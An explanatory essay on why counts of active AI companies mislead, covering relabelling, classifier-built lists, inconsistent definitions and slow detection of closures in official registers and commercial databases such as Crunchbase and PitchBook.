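# Counting active AI companies when closures and acquisitions go unrecorded

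## What a count of active companies adds and subtracts

A count of active companies is the number of listed firms that the list's publisher considers to be operating. Governments, universities and commercial data firms publish such counts for artificial intelligence, and ministers, investors and forecasters commonly read a rising count as a sign that the industry is growing. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the number of active AI companies in the country at 5,862, up from 3,713 a year earlier. Most publishers give the total but little information about why it changed.

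The total is a stock, the number of companies on the list at one date. A flow is the number of events of one kind during a period, such as the companies founded or shut in a year. A town's population is also a stock. It can rise because births exceed deaths, because people move in, or because the council extends the boundary to take in a suburb, and the census total alone does not show which happened.

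### The accounting identity

For a list of companies, the stock at the end of a period follows from the stock at the beginning:

closing stock = opening stock + births + firms relabelled in − closures − acquisitions that end a firm − firms relabelled out + corrections to the data

A birth is the start of a new company. A closure is the end of a company's activity with no buyer to carry it on. An acquisition, the purchase of one company by another, reduces the count only if the acquired company stops being a separate unit.

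Relabelling moves an existing company into or out of the count because the company's description or the counting rule has changed. When an accounting-software firm adds a chatbot and the words "AI-powered" to its website, a list of AI companies gains a member although no new company has been founded. The British study attributes the entry of 165 large firms in 2024 partly to how companies now describe their products. Rule changes can have much larger effects. In 2008 British statisticians extended one of their business counts from firms registered for value added tax (VAT) to firms registered for either VAT or PAYE, the system through which employers pay income tax on wages. This added around 450,000 businesses to the count, according to the *Guide to the business population and demographics statistics publications*, which BEIS, the UK's business ministry, issued in 2022.

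The remaining changes to the count are corrections. The publisher deletes duplicates, adds old firms it had missed, and removes records that never described a working business. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) made one such correction from its 2021 edition onwards, removing businesses that had a live company number but were registered for neither VAT nor PAYE.

The identity holds by definition, but two successive totals determine only the net sum of all the flows, not the size of each one. It also holds only for the publisher's list, which records each event when the publisher learns of it. If 100 companies stop operating in one year and the publisher finds out two years later, the list overstates the number of active companies by 100 in the meantime, then records the 100 departures two years late.

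### What the list treats as one company

A count of companies depends on what is treated as one company. The simplest unit is the legal unit, such as a limited company with its own registry number. Eurostat (2024), the statistical office of the European Union, instead uses the enterprise, which it defines as the smallest combination of legal units that produces goods or services as one organisation and has some autonomy in its decisions, especially over its current resources. Lists drawn from websites or app stores may in effect count brands or products.

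A hypothetical speech-recognition start-up has a holding company and two subsidiaries, and sells two products under one brand. It counts as three legal units, one enterprise, two products and one brand. A larger software firm then buys it, moves the staff into its own teams, drops the brand, discontinues both products and leaves the three legal shells on the register. The correct count of legal units stays the same, while the correct counts of enterprises and brands each fall by one and the correct count of products falls by two.

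Official statistics have the same problem. Poland's statistical office publishes national figures that treat each legal unit as one enterprise, and these differ from the figures it sends to Eurostat. In Britain, registrations sometimes multiply without a matching increase in what most people would call businesses. ONS lists personal service companies, virtual offices and foreign internet sellers among the reasons many registrations can share one postcode. Of the businesses born in the West Midlands in 2019, 30.6% survived to 2024, compared with 38.4% nationally. ONS attributes the low rate to a surge of births in business administration and support services, followed by two years of high deaths, largely the result of multiple registrations at the same address.

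A count also gives every unit the same weight. ONS warns that its figures count the death of a sole trader the same as the death of a company with dozens of workers.

### What "active" can mean

The word "active" may stand for any of at least six tests, and each lets through firms that another would stop:

- Not known to be dead. Nobody has reported the firm's end, so an abandoned start-up passes.
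- Registered. The legal unit still exists, so an empty shell passes.
- Filing accounts. Someone still sends in the paperwork, which a dormant company may also do.
- Trading. The firm has sales. A research company that has yet to sell anything fails.
- Employing. The firm has at least one employee. Founders who work without staff fail.
- Recently funded. The firm has raised outside money within some set period. A profitable firm that needs no investors fails.

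Statistical agencies combine several signs of activity. Eurostat counts an enterprise as active in a calendar year if it had any turnover, employment or investment that year. Britain's ONS requires turnover or employment, so a firm that spent the year only buying equipment would be active under Eurostat's definition but not the ONS's.

The choice of test matters a good deal for young firms. ONS recorded 317,440 business births in 2024, but only 294,485 if a firm must have at least one employee to count, and 96,750 if it must have two. In information and communication, the industry group that includes most software companies, the corresponding numbers are 22,575, 21,790 and 4,940. Requiring an employee also changes what births and deaths mean. An old firm that hires its first employee counts as a birth, and a firm that lets its last employee go counts as a death, even if it keeps trading.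 As a result, information and communication had more deaths in 2024 among employers (21,055) than among all businesses (20,635).

A count also depends on the period it covers. BEIS describes two ONS publications that draw on the same register of British businesses. One counts firms live on a single date in March, while the other counts every firm active at any time in the year, so a company that closed in February is still included in that year's total. BEIS's own publication adds an estimate of the very small businesses that never registered for tax as traders or employers.

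Counts of British businesses therefore differ widely. *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports an official estimate of 5.6 million, which includes the unregistered self-employed. *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline* (Ingham, 2026) gives 2,889,575 active businesses on the ONS measure. The register itself held 2.73 million on 31 March 2025, according to *Chart of the week business births and deaths* (2026) from the accountancy body ICAEW. For comparison, the British AI study used 1,427,165 businesses with at least one employee in 2024. The differences of a year or two in the dates explain very little of the gap.

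### Births and deaths in official statistics

Firm demography studies the births, survival and deaths of companies, much as demography does for people. Its common reference is the manual on business demography statistics that Eurostat and the OECD published in 2007. The European and British business demography statistics draw on the manual's definitions, as does the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Guidelines on the use of statistical business registers for business demography* (2018).

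Under these rules a birth is the creation of a combination of production factors, meaning jobs, equipment and the like, with no other enterprise involved. A death is the dissolution of such a combination, again with no other enterprise involved. Mergers, takeovers, break-ups and restructurings produce neither. The reasoning is that when one firm buys another and keeps its staff and products, the economy has lost a name and perhaps nothing else, and a statistic that recorded a death would report a destruction that did not take place. (A firm can even survive the end of its own legal unit: Eurostat counts it as a survivor if a new legal unit, set up for the purpose, takes over its production factors.)

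Changes of activity are also excluded, and this may be the most important exclusion for a count of AI companies. Eurostat does not count a firm as a birth if it enters a sub-population only by changing its activity, or as a death if it leaves that way. Such moves cancel out across the whole economy, since a firm that leaves retail for logistics is still one firm. They need not cancel out within a sub-population such as AI companies, where firms relabelled as AI companies can outnumber newly founded ones.

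Under the manual's rules, a dormant enterprise that starts up again within two years counts as having existed all along, with no death and no second birth. Statisticians therefore cannot confirm a death until the two years have passed. EU countries must report births and active enterprises to Eurostat within 18 months of the end of the year in question, but they have 30 months to report final deaths. ONS publishes sooner by estimating how many firms will come back and subtracting them from the deaths, and it treats the latest two years as provisional. BEIS points out that a British firm's birth may also be recorded some time after it began to trade, because the firm enters the figures when it first shows up as active on the tax-based register.

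The British series, in thousands, is good enough to try the identity on:

| Year | Active at any time in the year | Births | Deaths | Change left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,889 | 364 | 303 | |
| 2020 | 2,897 | 333 | 300 | −22 |
| 2021 | 2,940 | 364 | 328 | −21 |
| 2022 | 2,925 | 337 | 345 | −24 |
| 2023 | 2,870 | 316 | 309 | −26 |
| 2024 | 2,860 | 317 | 280 | −18 |

In 2024, births exceeded deaths by 37,000, yet the active count fell by 11,000. This mismatch comes mostly from the definition of "active". A firm that died in 2024 was still active at some time that year, so its death lowers the count only in 2025. The expected count for 2024 is therefore the 2,870,000 firms active in 2023, minus the 309,000 that died during 2023, plus the 317,000 born in 2024, or 2,878,000. That leaves 18,000 firms unaccounted for. The last column repeats the calculation for each year.

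The remainder is always negative and fairly steady, at 18,000 to 26,000 firms a year. Mergers and takeovers are a natural explanation, since they remove a firm without counting as a death, and pauses and corrections to the register probably contribute. The published table does not separate these causes. The remainder is under 1% of the stock each year, but it adds up to 111,000 firms over five years, even in one of the better-documented business populations. ICAEW reports that the register grew by 28,470 businesses in 2025, which is 313,715 births minus 285,245 deaths. For 2024, the same subtraction on the annual figures would have given an increase when the stock actually fell.

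The count can also stay nearly the same while the businesses in it change. Ingham's figure of 2,889,575 active businesses is only 460 above the 2019 level, though Britain had about 1.67 million business births from 2020 to 2024 alone.

### Three industries that grow by a fifth

Statisticians measure this turnover as churn. DBnomics' *Business demography main derived indicators*, a copy of Eurostat's data, defines churn as the birth rate plus the death rate, each calculated by dividing the year's events by the number of enterprises active that year. Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* gives the European Union a birth rate of 10.5% and a preliminary death rate of 8.7% for 2022. Churn was therefore 19.2%, while births exceeded deaths by only 1.8% of active enterprises.

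Churn helps to tell apart three invented industries, each of which grows from 1,000 firms to 1,200 in a year:

| | Founding industry | Revolving industry | Relabelled industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Births | 250 | 600 | 50 |
| Firms relabelled in | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Closures | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| Closing stock | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Active at any time in the year | 1,250 | 1,600 | 1,250 |
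| Churn | 24% | 62.5% | 8% |

A publisher that shows only year-end totals would report 20% growth three times over.

In the founding industry, new firms arrive and few leave, so a minister can fairly say the sector is expanding. A forecaster should still ask how old the firms are, because if most are recent start-ups, their failures may be still to come. The forecaster should also ask how the publisher finds closures. If another 150 firms had shut unrecorded, the list would look the same, but the true growth would be 5%.

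The revolving industry also grows by 200 firms, but from 600 births and 400 closures, so modest changes in either can alter its growth sharply. If births fall by a tenth and closures rise by a tenth, its growth halves to 100 firms, while the same shock leaves the founding industry growing by 170. A forecaster has to project the revolving industry's births and closures separately, because last year's net growth is a poor guide to next year's. The 400 closures are also a policy matter in themselves, since they leave staff looking for work and customers without a supplier. Economists who welcome this much churn believe that better firms replace worse ones, but ONS notes that its register cannot supply the productivity estimates needed to check.

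In the relabelled industry, births and closures cancel, and all the growth comes from 200 firms that already existed. Some of them may have built real AI products, in which case the technology is spreading through older companies and a minister has good reason to be interested. Others may have changed only their websites. Either way, the minister would be wrong to credit a start-up programme with 200 new firms, and most of the jobs in those firms were already in the employment figures. Relabelling is also hard to forecast because it has no natural pace. Most firms in the rest of the economy could adopt the label, and they can drop it as quickly as they took it up.

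## How a company gets into an AI count

Business registers have no official code for AI companies, so statisticians cannot count them by looking up a code. Each publisher builds its own list, and its method determines which firms are included.

### Why there is no official list

Statistical offices sort businesses using numbered industry classifications. The United Nations maintains a worldwide one, ISIC, and the European Union bases its own, NACE, on it. The United States, Canada and Mexico share NAICS, and Britain has the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC). The international systems have all been revised in the 2020s or are being revised now, and none of them has a class for AI yet.

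According to Hancock's *International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) Rev 5*, telecommunications, programming and computing infrastructure moved into their own section, and the old class for computer programming split into one for video games and one for "Other computer programming activities". The second class covers both firms that train neural networks and firms that write payroll software. NACE makes a similar change at the top level, according to the *NACE Rev. 2.1 Manual and Guidelines*, and also has no AI class. UNSD, the UN's statistics division, includes cybersecurity in the existing classes for software development and consultancy.

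The next version of NAICS, the North American industry classification, is due in 2027. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) describes new industries in the Canadian edition, including electric-vehicle batteries and short-term rentals, but none for AI. The agency considered reviewing the subsector that contains data centres, partly because of their role in AI, but ran out of time and put the question off to the following revision. Its *What We Heard Report* summarises public proposals that mention data centres, drones and social media influencers, but no AI industry. For the United States, *Take Action*, a campaign page of the US Women's Chamber of Commerce (USWCC), lists the codes that the government proposed in 2026 to merge or split. None covers software or data processing, so the proposal does not appear to create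 an AI industry.

The main obstacle is how industry classification systems define an industry. In the Federal Register's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024), the US Office of Management and Budget defines an industry as a group of workplaces with similar production processes, whatever they sell. A doctor's office, a hospital and a walk-in clinic may all give flu shots, but they belong to three industries, so counting flu shots requires a separate classification of products. Similarly, a chip designer, a software company and a drug-discovery laboratory can all sell AI, while a team that builds a fraud-detection model needs much the same staff and equipment as any other software team. A new industry must also contain enough workplaces for agencies to publish figures without exposing individual firms.

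Analysts who rely on the existing industry codes get poor results. In *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissions the government's AI study, compared its list of 107,082 digital and technology companies with the SIC codes that fit them best. The codes miss 21% of the listed companies, and 61% of the companies they include are not on the list. The codes therefore include about 217,000 companies, twice as many as the list. Some of the extra companies may have a suitable code but no recorded website, and DSIT leaves such companies out. But DSIT used industry codes to choose nine tenths of its list, so the codes would presumably do worse for AI alone.

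### Ways to build a list

The simplest method is to search company descriptions for words such as "machine learning". DSIT's *AI Sector Study*, a methodological appendix to the first British count, describes how researchers gathered 3,421 possible AI companies, mostly with software from Glass.ai, a firm that reads company websites in bulk. Just under a third of these also appeared in other sources, such as company and investment databases. The researchers then drew up 217 keywords and categories, using language models and workshops with academics, officials and industry, and filtered the list down to 3,170.

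The number of companies a keyword search finds depends on the keywords used. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath, 2026) tabulates the keywords of 3,143 active British AI organisations. "Machine learning" appears 2,773 times and "artificial intelligence" 2,260 times. If each keyword was counted once per organisation, a search for "artificial intelligence" alone would miss more than a quarter of them. Adding keywords finds more of these organisations but also brings in companies that only mention AI, such as a restaurant chain that has blogged about its booking chatbot.

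A website classifier learns from examples instead of relying on fixed words. Researchers label some sites as AI companies and others as not, and an algorithm works out which combinations of words separate the two groups, then scores every other site. The classifier can find firms that use unexpected vocabulary, but its results depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples.

Membership and grant lists contain firms that somebody has already vetted, so few of them don't belong. Ashraf and colleagues began with WAIFinder, a catalogue of 3,280 AI-related organisations from UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder. They removed incubators, accelerators and funding bodies, used Glass.ai to look for newer firms, and checked registration dates against LinkedIn and Companies House, the British company registry. Such lists over-represent firms that join associations and apply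 for grants, and a profitable company that does neither may never appear.

Investor databases record firms when they raise money. Tech Nation, which supports British start-ups, takes the AI total in its *UK AI Sector Spotlight* (2025) from one of these databases, Dealroom. The total covers only venture-backed firms. Tech Nation says most technology companies now use AI, so it restricts its analysis to start-ups whose core product depends on AI and to makers of models, computing infrastructure and tools.

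The last method, a search of registered business purposes, gives by far the largest totals. A Chinese company registers a business scope, a list of activities it may carry on, and founders often draft it broadly to avoid amending it later. Commercial data services such as Qichacha search these lists, and by 2024 Chinese media were citing their counts of more than a million "AI-related" companies. China's industry ministry then counted about 4,500 core AI companies. The registry count is more than 200 times larger because it includes any firm that has reserved the right to work on AI, and many of them may never do so.

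### What the Dutch found on 713,000 websites

Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, has used a website classifier to count AI companies. Its first attempt, in 2021, gave no reliable number, partly because the office had defined AI companies too loosely when it chose examples for the classifier. For its second attempt, described in *AI-producing companies*, the office counted a company only if its main activity was producing AI systems, which excluded firms that only use AI. Reviewers asked whether a company would cease to exist or be substantially different if it did not produce AI systems.

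In early 2024 the office matched a commercial list of more than 7 million web addresses to its business register. This left 713,000 company websites, and the office collected up to 200 pages from each. It then assembled a training set of known cases from members of the Dutch AI Coalition, recipients of grants from the AiNed investment programme, and a Google search. Reviewers checked each case against the definition, then checked further likely sites found by a simple statistical model trained on these cases. The final training set had 294 websites of AI companies and 2,436 of other companies.

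The best single model was a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees. Of 200 randomly chosen sites that it flagged, only four belonged to AI companies. The office then trained six more forests on different mixtures of examples and kept a site only if at least six of the seven gave it a high probability. That left 1,281 candidates, of which 293 passed a manual review.

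The combined models were very accurate by ordinary standards, wrongly flagging 988 of more than 712,000 sites, or about one in 720. Most of the candidates were still wrong because AI companies are so rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites produces some 7,000 false alarms in a population this size, against a few hundred true finds. Any publisher that runs a classifier over a whole economy has this problem, and if it skips the manual check, most of the companies it counts will be false alarms.

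Statistics Netherlands then merged the 293 confirmed sites with the 294 in the training set, which gave 450 websites belonging to 402 companies. The two groups must therefore have shared 137 sites, so the models added 156 that staff did not already know. Only 63% of the 402 companies belonged to the information and communication industry, which is further evidence against counting by industry code. Another 23% were in specialised business services and 5% in manufacturing.

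The number of missed firms is harder to establish. The 1,281 candidates included over 90% of the AI sites already known, but the office chose its combination of models partly for that result, so the figure probably overstates how well they find unknown ones. Checking a random sample of rejected sites would not help much. If 300 AI companies were among the rejected sites, a reviewer who read 10,000 of those sites would expect to find about four, but could find one or eight by chance.

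Nearly 140 of the AI websites that staff had found by hand were missing from the pool of 713,000, in some cases perhaps because the site or the company was newer than the matching exercise. That is a large number compared with the training set of 294. If the pool was equally incomplete for companies nobody had yet found, the models had no chance of finding perhaps another 140 sites. Statistics Netherlands accepts that it may have missed companies but doubts that any were large, since the most influential ones have probably joined the coalition or won a grant. This seems reasonable, and it means that the published total covers the leading Dutch AI firms better than the small ones.

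### Five totals for one country

The methods differ widely in Britain. The lists below all cover the country's AI companies in or around 2024 and 2025. The Data City's *UK Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* is an undated web page from a firm that sells lists built with website classifiers.

| Source | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2024 | 5,862 | Companies that develop or sell AI products and services, even as a small part of their business; firms that only use AI are out |
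| UK government, dedicated firms only | 3,292 | Companies whose main revenue comes from their own AI |
| Ashraf and colleagues, to 2024 | 4,392 | Companies and universities, including 478 that have since dissolved |
| Tech Nation, early 2025 | over 2,300 | Start-ups with venture capital and AI at the core of the product |
| The Data City | 2,046 | Companies in AI infrastructure, products and services |

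The largest total is nearly three times the smallest. Definitions explain only part of the spread. Removing dissolved organisations lowers the Cambridge total to 3,914, and requiring venture capital shrinks Tech Nation's. But The Data City has the shortest list even though it aims to cover the whole AI supply chain, from computing power to maintenance services. It gives a second figure, 2,091, elsewhere on the same page. DSIT helped to create The Data City's classification in 2024, the year for which the department's own study found 5,862 companies.

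The ranking also reverses when the measure is turnover. The Data City reports £273.8 billion for its companies, more than eleven times the £23.9 billion in the government's study. The government counts only the part of a diversified firm's revenue that it attributes to AI, whereas The Data City presumably counts everything the firm earns. London's share also depends on the list. It has about two thirds of the companies in Tech Nation's regional table but 41% of the active organisations that Ashraf and colleagues found, probably because venture investors cluster there more than AI firms do.

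Any of these definitions is usable if it stays the same from year to year. If two publishers use different definitions, comparing one's total for 2023 with the other's for 2024 could show a boom or a collapse that didn't happen.

### Old firms, new words

Relabelling can raise a count even under a fixed definition. Firms may start to describe themselves differently, or a publisher may read more of what they had already written.

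The British study has evidence of both. Perspective Economics, the consultancy that led it, reports that AI revenue growth "inevitably includes an element of product and service relabelling", for example from data analytics to AI. Diversified firms supplied 96% of that growth. The large firms newly in scope in 2024 included two long-established businesses, the computer company Fujitsu, for data analytics, and the London Stock Exchange Group, for analytics tools. The researchers tightened their criteria for 2024 because references to AI had multiplied so much on company websites, but they also had better coverage of web data than before. The tighter criteria would lower the count and the better coverage would probably raise it, but the study does not measure either effect.

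Reading more of each company's website can greatly increase the count. Suppose a software firm has 40 web pages, two of which mention its AI product. A program that reads five pages at random has a 24% chance of finding at least one of them, and a program that reads 20 has a 76% chance. Among a thousand such firms, the first program would find about 240 and the second about 760. A publisher that switched from the first to the second between editions would report that the industry had tripled in size, even though the firms' websites had not changed.

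Other firms overstate their use of AI. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false statements about their use of AI. Third parties also mislabel firms. In 2019 the London investor MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found no evidence of AI that mattered to the business in about 40% of them. In many of these cases, a third-party database had applied the label. Any list that takes its categories from such a database can repeat its errors.

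During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, companies had a strong incentive to adopt internet-style names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, found that shares of listed companies that did so gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. After the crash, investors rewarded companies for dropping such names. A count of internet companies by name would have risen and fallen with the stock market, and an AI count that relies on self-description could do the same.

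If a publisher sorts each year's new entries by registration year, it can easily see which firms are older.

### Why the latest year looks low

A new company is hard to find. It may have no website for months, and a British private company has up to 21 months from registration to file its first accounts. Investor databases are also slow to record early funding rounds, so Tech Nation counts only rounds above $2 million when it tracks the number of deals.

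Any series by founding date shows too few companies in its latest years until later editions add the ones researchers missed. Suppose an industry gains 650 new companies every year, and researchers find 40% of them by the end of their first year, 75% a year later and all of them after that. A list compiled at the end of 2024 would show 650 companies founded in 2022, 488 in 2023 and 260 in 2024, a steep fall even though the number founded each year had not changed.

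The first edition of the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (DSIT, 2023) put the peak in company registrations at 429, in 2018. The 2024 edition shows registrations still trending upwards, to about 650 in 2023, and says its figure for 2024 is likely to rise. Late discovery of companies is probably not the only reason the figures changed. A company that registered in 2019 and turned to AI in 2024 is counted under 2019, so relabelling also raises the counts for earlier years.

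By contrast, Ashraf and colleagues find registrations falling, from 425 in 2022 to 258 in 2023 and 219 in 2024, and interpret this as a shift towards slower growth and consolidation. However, their 2023 figure is only about 40% of the government's, and the decline falls in the years where late discovery of companies would produce one. Some of the decline may be real, but a reader could tell only by repeating the search a year or two later and seeing how much the 2023 and 2024 figures had risen. A publisher that keeps its old editions can use the size of past revisions to correct the figure for its newest year.

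The published totals also arrive late. In early 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government about an 85% increase in AI companies "between 2023 and 2025". The increase had happened between 2022 and 2024, and the minister replied that the 2025 figure was not yet available because of data lags, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary answers. When DSIT published its wider technology statistics in June 2026, the AI part still used 2024 data, so it could not include companies founded in 2025.

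## How closed companies stay on the list or vanish from it

Closures usually take longer than foundings to appear in the data, because founders want customers and investors to find a new company, but hardly anyone has a reason to report that a company has closed. The time between an event and its appearance in the data is the detection delay. A company that has stopped operating but is still listed as active is an unrecorded closure. Some publishers instead delete closed companies from their lists, which leaves no record there that the companies existed.

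### A failing company in the official registers

A hypothetical British start-up sells software for reading medical scans. It raises its last funding round in March 2022, loses most of its staff in the summer of 2023, and stops trading on 30 September. Its website goes offline a few months later, when nobody renews the domain. The company's financial year ends in December, and it has filed every document on time so far.

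Companies House has no way to tell that the staff have gone or that the website is down. Its first sign of trouble is usually a late document. A private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file its accounts, so the accounts for 2023 fall due on 30 September 2024, a full year after the company stopped trading. (The confirmation statement, a yearly check of the company's details, may fall due sooner.)

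The registrar then has to establish that the company is no longer operating. According to the official guidance, *Strike off, dissolution and restoration*, the registrar may suspect this if documents have not arrived, mail comes back undelivered, or the company has no directors. Under the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the registrar writes to the company, writes again if it doesn't reply, and after another 14 days without a reply can publish a notice in the Gazette, the official newspaper. The registrar must then wait at least two months before striking the company off, and the company legally dissolves only when a further notice appears. *Dissolved companies*, a government page on the procedure, estimates that the whole process takes about six months, though it allows three months after the first notice instead of two. If the registrar starts in October 2024, the start-up dissolves around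 April 2025, a year and a half after it stopped trading.

The directors can have the company struck off sooner by applying once it has gone three months without trading. The same two months' notice applies, so the earliest possible date is about the start of March 2024. Directors also have an incentive to apply, because the registrar does not normally pursue late-filing penalties against a company that applies.

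The recorded date of a closure depends on who publishes the figures. A faster ONS series, drawn from weekly Companies House data, counts a closure when the directors apply to close the company or when the first Gazette notice appears. Companies House counts it at dissolution, at least two months later.

Until the strike-off process begins, the register shows a start-up as active. Inform Direct's *What does the Company Status Mean and how can I Change it*, a help page from a company-records software firm, explains that this label means only that the company exists and faces no proposal to strike it off, so a dormant company counts as active. The headline total, which Companies House (2024) calls the "total register", also includes companies in liquidation and those in the course of dissolution. Its "effective register" excludes both.

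According to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026*, 438,990 of the 5,479,045 companies on the register, or about one in twelve, were in the course of dissolution at the end of March. During that quarter 190,836 companies dissolved. At that rate, the companies in the course of dissolution equaled about seven months of dissolutions.

The change in the register's size does not always equal the number of companies added minus the number dissolved. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026) reports that the register shrank in a quarter when more companies joined or returned than dissolved. Companies leave the total when the registrar strikes them off, but they count as dissolved only when the Gazette, which publishes these notices on Tuesdays, confirms it. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK July to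 September 2025* reports that about 27,000 companies were between these two steps on 30 June 2025. Creditors or former directors can generally ask a court to restore a company within six years of its dissolution, and the law then treats it as if it had never been dissolved.

Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, which voids a corporation's charter when its franchise tax goes unpaid for a year. Each year's tax is due by the following 1 March, so if the scan-reading start-up were a Delaware corporation, it would owe tax for 2023 in March 2024 and lose its charter in March 2025. Delaware does not collect company accounts, so missing accounts would not reveal the closure sooner.

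### The same company in the commercial databases

Investor databases usually record the March 2022 funding round quickly because founders and investors like to announce it. Companies rarely announce that they have run out of money, so the people who maintain the databases have to infer the closure or wait for a tip.

Crunchbase, a widely used start-up database, has two status fields, both reproduced in NodePit's *Lookup an Organization*, a page for software that queries Crunchbase. "Operating status" is either "active" or "closed", while "status" is "operating", "closed", "IPO" or "was acquired". A third field gives the closing date. The field descriptions set no minimum level of sales, staff or recent activity for a company to count as active. Crunchbase gathers its information from its users and 4,000 data partnerships, and Fortune (2023) reported that it also had AI tools to check whether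 companies were still in business. A start-up therefore becomes "closed" when a user, a partner or one of these tools flags it, which could take weeks or years after its website goes offline.

PitchBook, which sells data on private companies to investors, often learns of a failure late and does not know exactly when it happened, according to the technical documentation for its exit-prediction model (PitchBook, 2023, updated June 2026). The model therefore predicts when a start-up will be bought or go public, but not when it will fail. For its training data, PitchBook assumes that a company with no venture round for more than six years has either failed or become self-sustaining, which puts companies that closed without telling anyone in the same category as profitable ones that no longer need investors. Of the 58,245 companies the model could have assessed at the start of 2023, about 30%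 had a known outcome by mid-2026. The other 41,000 or so still counted as venture-backed, and an unknown number of them have presumably stopped operating.

Two of PitchBook's practices probably add to the delay. PitchBook stops regularly updating a company's profile once the company falls outside its tracking scope, according to its *Help* page on what it tracks. It also urges firms to keep their own profiles current, which a firm without staff will not do.

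Tracxn, an Indian market-data firm, keeps a list of dead start-ups called the Deadpool. The Business of Fashion reported that Tracxn chose candidates by looking for shrinking teams, suspended operations and falling user traffic. Such signals appear early but are hard to interpret, since a team can shrink because the company has dropped a product. sridevivr's *AI Startup Survival Tracker*, a one-person project, shows this difficulty. It scores 578 AI start-ups, mostly graduates of the accelerator Y Combinator, on seven public signals that include website uptime, hiring and code updates. In May 2026 it rated 51 "likely dead" and 24 "thriving", but it put 389, two thirds of the total, on a watchlist.

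The invented start-up could therefore have any of these closing dates:

| Record | What puts the closure there | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracxn | Fewer staff, less traffic | From mid-2023 |
| Crunchbase | A report or an automated check | No fixed date |
| Companies House, directors apply | Three months without trading, then notice | March 2024 at the earliest |
| Delaware, if incorporated there | A year of unpaid franchise tax | March 2025 |
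| Companies House, registrar acts | Late accounts, letters, then notice | About April 2025 |
| PitchBook's model, if nobody reports the failure | Six years without a venture round | March 2028 |

Any count built on one of these sources has the same delay. Tech Nation's total, for example, includes a closed start-up for as long as Dealroom lists it as active, unless Tech Nation checks separately.

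### Four counts of Indian closures

Press reports of Tracxn's figures for India show how much a count of closures can vary. In July 2024, Gupta (2024) reported in *Business Standard* that there were 5,868 closures in 2021, 1,720 in 2023 and only four so far in 2024, and linked the fall to better economic conditions. Nine months later, The Wire's *More than 28,000 Startups Shut Shop in Last Two Years* (2025) gave far higher Tracxn figures. Storyboard18's *729 startups shut in 2025 as regulation, governance reshape India’s tech landscape* (2025) gave much lower ones in December 2025. The news site Entrackr counted no more than 28 shutdowns in any of the three years.

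| Source | Closures in 2023 | Closures in 2024 | Closures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracxn, in Gupta, July 2024 | 1,720 | 4 (to early July) | |
| Tracxn, in The Wire, April 2025 | 15,921 | 12,717 | |
| Tracxn, in Storyboard18, December 2025 | | 978 | 729 |
| Entrackr | 15 | 17 | 28 |

Detection delay probably explains much of the first change. The Wire notes that a closure can mean anything from bankruptcy to more than a year of inactivity. A start-up that became inactive in May 2024 could not meet the inactivity test by July 2024, so the count of four closures was almost no evidence of business conditions. Delay cannot explain why the 2024 figure then fell from 12,717 to 978. The later figure must cover a narrower group, perhaps only technology companies, or use a different definition. It may also be an error, because Storyboard18 also gives 978 as the number of start-ups founded in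 2025.

When a member of parliament asked for start-up closures in 2023, 2024 and 2025 by state, India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry answered with a running total in *Startup India Scheme* (2025). Of the 197,692 start-ups the government had ever recognised, 6,385 (3.2%) were dissolved or struck off by the end of October 2025. The ministry said it had observed no increase in closures. By comparison, nearly 10% of British businesses died in 2024 alone. The two populations differ, but a gap this wide suggests that many Indian start-ups stop operating without completing the legal steps to close.

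### What an audit found

Outsiders can rarely check a commercial database, because they don't know what became of the companies in it. In 2011, Maats and colleagues checked the two main databases of the time, VentureXpert and VentureSource, against the true outcomes of investments by 40 venture capital funds formed between 1993 and 2003. They gathered these outcomes from outside sources and, for two of the funds, from a large investor in them. *Venture Capital Data* (Kaplan and Lerner, 2017) summarises the results.

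Both databases understated failure. VentureXpert listed under 10% of the investments as defunct when the true share was over 20%, so it missed more than half of the failures. Its coverage of outcomes also dropped sharply in the most recent years, which Maats and colleagues took as a sign that its owner had stopped investing in new data.

VentureSource recorded outcomes more accurately, but it left out more of the companies backed by the two funds with full records, and most of the missing companies had failed. A database with such omissions can have the right status for every company it lists and still make venture capital look safer than it is.

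The audit is old, and both databases are from an earlier generation. Kaplan and Lerner noted in 2017 that newer ones, including Crunchbase and PitchBook, had not yet faced the same scrutiny. Automated checks may well have shortened the delay since then, though PitchBook's 2026 documentation suggests that the problem persists.

### How large the error becomes

Simple arithmetic shows how much a steady delay in detecting closures inflates a list. Suppose the true number of companies grows at a rate g each year, and a share h of those open at the start of the year close during it. The publisher finds and removes a share r of the closed companies that were still on the list at the start of the year. For simplicity, the publisher lists every new company as soon as it opens.

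Write N for the true stock and U for the unrecorded closures, both at the start of a year. During the year, hN companies close and join U, while the publisher removes rU. The change in U is therefore hN − rU. In a steadily growing industry, U settles at a fixed share of N, which means that it also has to grow at the rate g. Its change is then gU, and setting the two expressions equal gives:

gU = hN − rU, so U/N = h/(r + g)

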